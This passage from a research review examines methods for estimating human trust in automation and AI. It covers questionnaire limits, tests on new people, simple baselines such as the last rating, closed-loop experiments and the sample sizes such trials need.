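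Longer questionnaires also have problems. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that two trust questionnaires measured different things, so a model that matches one may not match the other. A long questionnaire may also be too general to reflect recent experience. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of images, which differed in how good the AI's predictions were. Which set participants saw explained 6.4% of the variance in their ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variance in scores on a 30-item questionnaire at the end.

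*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, defends a single rating as effective for its purposes but acknowledges that the rating doesn't reveal the reasons behind the score. Random error in the ratings also limits how well any model can do. If someone's ratings scatter by 0.05 around their true trust, even a perfect estimate will have an RMSE of 0.05. Researchers could measure this scatter by asking for a rating twice when nothing has happened in between. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether an RMSE of 0.07 is nearly perfect or rather poor.

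Asking about trust might also change it. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, had 149 people classify abstract patterns with advice from an AI. Some answered a trust questionnaire before the first block of trials and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. Neither its timing nor its length affected how people used the advice. This is reassuring about a single questionnaire, but moving a slider after each of 100 trials is a much stronger prompt to think about trust. Trust could also change without affecting behaviour, which is what the study measured. A more direct test would have one group rate their trust after every trial and another only at the end, then compare the final ratings.

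Schrills and colleagues found only weak correlations between trust and dependence on the AI. People's dependence instead matched the reliability the researchers had told them to expect. Patton and Wickens also found a gap between trust and use in their review, where higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased use of the automation. Self-confidence may explain part of the gap. In the first experiment of *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low.

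These results mean that a model can estimate trust ratings accurately and still predict poorly whether a person will rely on the machine, which is often what a designer needs to know. The ratings may still be valid, because people don't always act on their attitudes.

### New people, or new moments from the same people?

Researchers can test a model on later data from the people they fitted it to, or on new people, which is harder. Much of the evidence comes from the first kind of test. Xu's models of drone supervisors predicted new sessions from the same supervisors, and most of the sensor models predicted new moments or trials from people already in the training data. Rindfuss and colleagues' model did worse when tested on new people.

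Guo and Yang tested their model on newcomers, but supplied it with up to 18 of each person's own ratings. Their result therefore shows that the model can estimate a newcomer's trust between ratings, but not that it could estimate the trust of someone who never gives any.

The average error of 0.072 is also uncertain. With a standard deviation of 0.053 across 39 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.055 to 0.089. The spread between people matters more to a designer, since it suggests that the error was above 0.12 for some of them. A system that adapts to everyone will adapt badly to the people it misjudges most, and a designer can learn little about them from the average.

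Tests without any ratings from the new person are rarer. Li and colleagues tested predictions of new people's choices but not of their reported trust, and Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested only four new drivers.

A model for general use would also have to work with new tasks and machines. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray's equation may apply only to their own experiment, because it requires measures of performance and faults specific to the plant they used. They add that the meaning of bodily signals depends heavily on the task. Soh and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training data, but kept similar ones in. A harder test would be to fit a model to data from people supervising drones, then apply it, without refitting, to people supervising a different kind of robot.

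### Could a simple guess do as well?

Few researchers compare their model with a serious alternative. In a review of 101 papers, Vinanzi and colleagues report that the vast majority compare a system that uses trust with the same system without it. They name only two papers that tested another method from the literature. The number should be at least three, because Guo and Yang's paper, which is among the 101, also did this.

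Guo and Yang left out OPTIMo's behavioural inputs to give all three models they compared the same data, so it is still unclear whether OPTIMo would have done better with the evidence Xu and Dudek designed it to use.

A simpler baseline is to assume that trust still equals the person's last rating, which requires no theory of trust and no data about the machine. Soh and colleagues' models clearly beat a similar baseline, in which trust never changes, but two demonstrations per person provide little evidence about tracking trust over a long session. Guo and Yang had 100 ratings from each person but did not report how well the last rating would have predicted trust.

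A rough calculation shows how strong a rival it could be. When people rate their trust every tenth trial, the last rating is between one and ten trials old. Suppose that trust moves by a random amount in each trial, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. After k trials, the typical gap between trust and the last rating is s × √k. Averaging the squared gaps over one to ten trials gives

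typical error = s × √5.5 ≈ 2.3 × s

This error equals the Beta model's error of 0.072 when s is about 0.03. If trust moved in this way by less than 3 points out of 100 per trial, the last rating would have been a better guess than the model's estimate.

The last rating predicts the next one less well when trust is steady and only the ratings scatter. If they scatter by 0.05, the typical error is 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07, because both ratings contain random error. Predicting with the average of all the person's past ratings would bring the error closer to 0.05. Since the last rating works well when trust drifts slowly, a trust model should predict better than both the last rating and the average. If it does, the machine's successes and failures probably add useful information. Guo and Yang's existing data would be enough for this comparison.

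Their published results contain one hint in the model's favour. When the gap between ratings grew from 2 to 25 trials, the model's error rose by 44%. Under the random movement described above, the error from simply repeating the last rating would have almost tripled. But if most of the variation was scatter around a steady level, that error would not have grown.

Researchers can also test predictions on which the models differ. The Beta model predicts that a failure lowers trust less after long experience with a machine. *How Can I Trust You?* found that drivers who met their first failure late lost about as much trust as those who met it early. This result doesn't support models in which trust changes less as experience grows, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the losses were equal.

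### Does acting on the estimate help?

A model that reproduces past data can still be wrong about the effect of a change. Hussein and colleagues describe a model by Clare of people scheduling tasks for a team of unmanned vehicles. It predicted that lower initial trust would improve performance, because operators would intervene more often. Clare then tried to lower some people's trust by presenting the automation negatively. Their overall performance was no different, but they made significantly more errors, perhaps because the extra interventions overloaded them.

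Among frequent video gamers, however, lowered trust led to better performance than heightened trust. The model's advice may therefore have been right for operators who could handle the extra work, though this result comes from one subgroup and needs to be replicated. The model also predicted that higher expectations would help. Clare showed operators how much progress high performers had made, but this probably frustrated the operators and lowered their expectations.

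Closed-loop tests guard against such surprises. The table lists the main tests, including some in which the system tracked a quantity close to trust. For each test, the last column gives a simple alternative that the experiment did not include.

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Result | Simple alternative not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: clearing a table | 201 online, 20 with a real robot | Planner that ignored trust | More points, fewer interventions | Moving the least fragile objects first |
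| Mangalindan and colleagues: collecting groceries | 18 | Robot that never asked for help | More points, higher trust | Asking for help with every hard object |
| Mangalindan and Srivastava: groceries plus a second task | 5 | Robot that never asked for help | More points | Asking for help with every hard object |
| Akash, Reid and Jain: choosing protective gear | 81 | Policy aimed only at high trust and low workload | Fewer simulated injuries, slower responses | A fixed display |
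| Akash, McMahon and colleagues: choosing armour | 197 | Fixed displays | Between the fixed displays in accuracy and speed | Images only with advice to wear light armour |
| Okamura and Yamada: finding potholes | 116 | No warnings | More inspection by hand after verbal warnings, no significant difference in accuracy | One warning when the storm began |
| Mun and colleagues: merging cars | 30 | Two fixed driving styles | More cooperation but less trust than with the accommodating style | Switching styles on a fixed schedule |
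| Srinivasan and Thomason: science questions with LLaMA | 30 per group | No adaptation | More correct decisions when trust was low or high | As many explanations at random moments |
| Ding and colleagues: chatbot for office tasks | 15 | Nothing | Estimated trust often unchanged after warnings | Any fixed design |

Most of these systems did better than a weak alternative on at least one measure. None of the experiments shows that inferring trust beats the best fixed design available. Srinivasan and Thomason came closest when they compared adaptive explanations with constant ones in tests with a simulated AI, but their system used reported trust instead of inferring it.

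Good fixed designs are not always easy to find. Before the skin-lesion task, Ventura and colleagues showed some participants examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The examples had little effect on calibration. A warning that small changes to an image could alter the AI's prediction affected calibration, but only on some measures. An adaptive system might do better than any such introduction, but researchers would need to test the two side by side to know.

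The choice of outcome also matters, because improving one may not improve another. Chen and colleagues' robot earned more points without making people more trusting on average. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits (2025)* cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing an AI's confidence improved trust calibration but not performance. Well-calibrated trust won't help people much if they know that an AI is probably wrong but have no better answer themselves.

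The evidence is weakest on safety, because the injuries in these experiments were simulated and participants lost only time because of them. Serious accidents are also too rare for small trials to detect. Even after 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, the true crash rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

### Can a rough estimate still be useful?

Supporters of trust estimation can reply that a machine can respond sensibly to trust without measuring it perfectly. Guo and Yang suggest, for example, that a home robot could try to regain its owner's trust after detecting an unexpected decline. The robot would need to detect a large change, which is easier than measuring the exact level.

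How accurate the estimate must be depends on the decision. In legal tasks, Ding and colleagues' chatbot system responded when estimated trust differed from estimated trustworthiness by more than 0.06. An estimator with Guo and Yang's typical error of 0.072 would be too crude for this. If the true difference were zero and the errors followed a normal distribution, the system would respond unnecessarily about 40% of the time.

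But even with a typical error of 0.13, the same estimator would put someone with trust of 0.3 or 0.8 on the wrong side of the midpoint between those values only about 3% of the time. Large differences do occur. In Ding and colleagues' trial, one participant's estimated trust was 0.27 below the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness at the start and 0.15 above it by the fourth step.

A rough estimate is worth having only if the best response differs between people who trust the machine and people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have low trust 30% of the time. An explanation then makes a correct decision 10 percentage points more likely, but at other times it distracts people and makes one 4 points less likely. Giving an explanation every time raises accuracy by only

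0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points

Now suppose that an estimator detects half of the low-trust moments, and that half of its detections are wrong. Explaining only when it detects low trust raises accuracy by

0.15 × 10 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.9 points

A perfect estimator would gain 3 points, but the poor one still does better than explaining every time. If explanations did no harm at other times, explaining every time would also gain 3 points, and the poor estimator would gain only 1.5. Designers should find out whether an explanation or warning harms anyone before they build a system that decides when to give it.

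If a pattern of gaze or clicks predicts when people will accept bad advice, a system can use it even if it reflects workload or perceived accuracy rather than trust. This is probably the best reply to doubts about self-report, but researchers would then need to show that the signal predicts harmful reliance in new people. They would also need to compare it with methods that leave trust out, such as the policy Jiang and colleagues used to teach a robot when to ask for help.

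A trial with matched pairs could provide the missing evidence. One member of each pair would receive explanations when the system estimated that their trust was low. The other would receive explanations at the same points in the task, regardless of their own trust. Both would receive the same number of explanations, so better decisions by the first group would show that the estimates had improved the timing. A third group should use the best fixed design from a pilot study. All three groups should rate their trust equally often or not at all, in case the ratings themselves have an effect.

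Such a trial would need more people than most experiments in the table had. In Chen and colleagues' online experiment, the advantage over a weak rival was 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 100 people per group, roughly the number in that experiment. If a good fixed rule achieved half of that advantage, detecting the remaining half would take almost 400 people per group. Researchers would need fewer people if each person used both designs, as long as using one did not change how people responded to the other.
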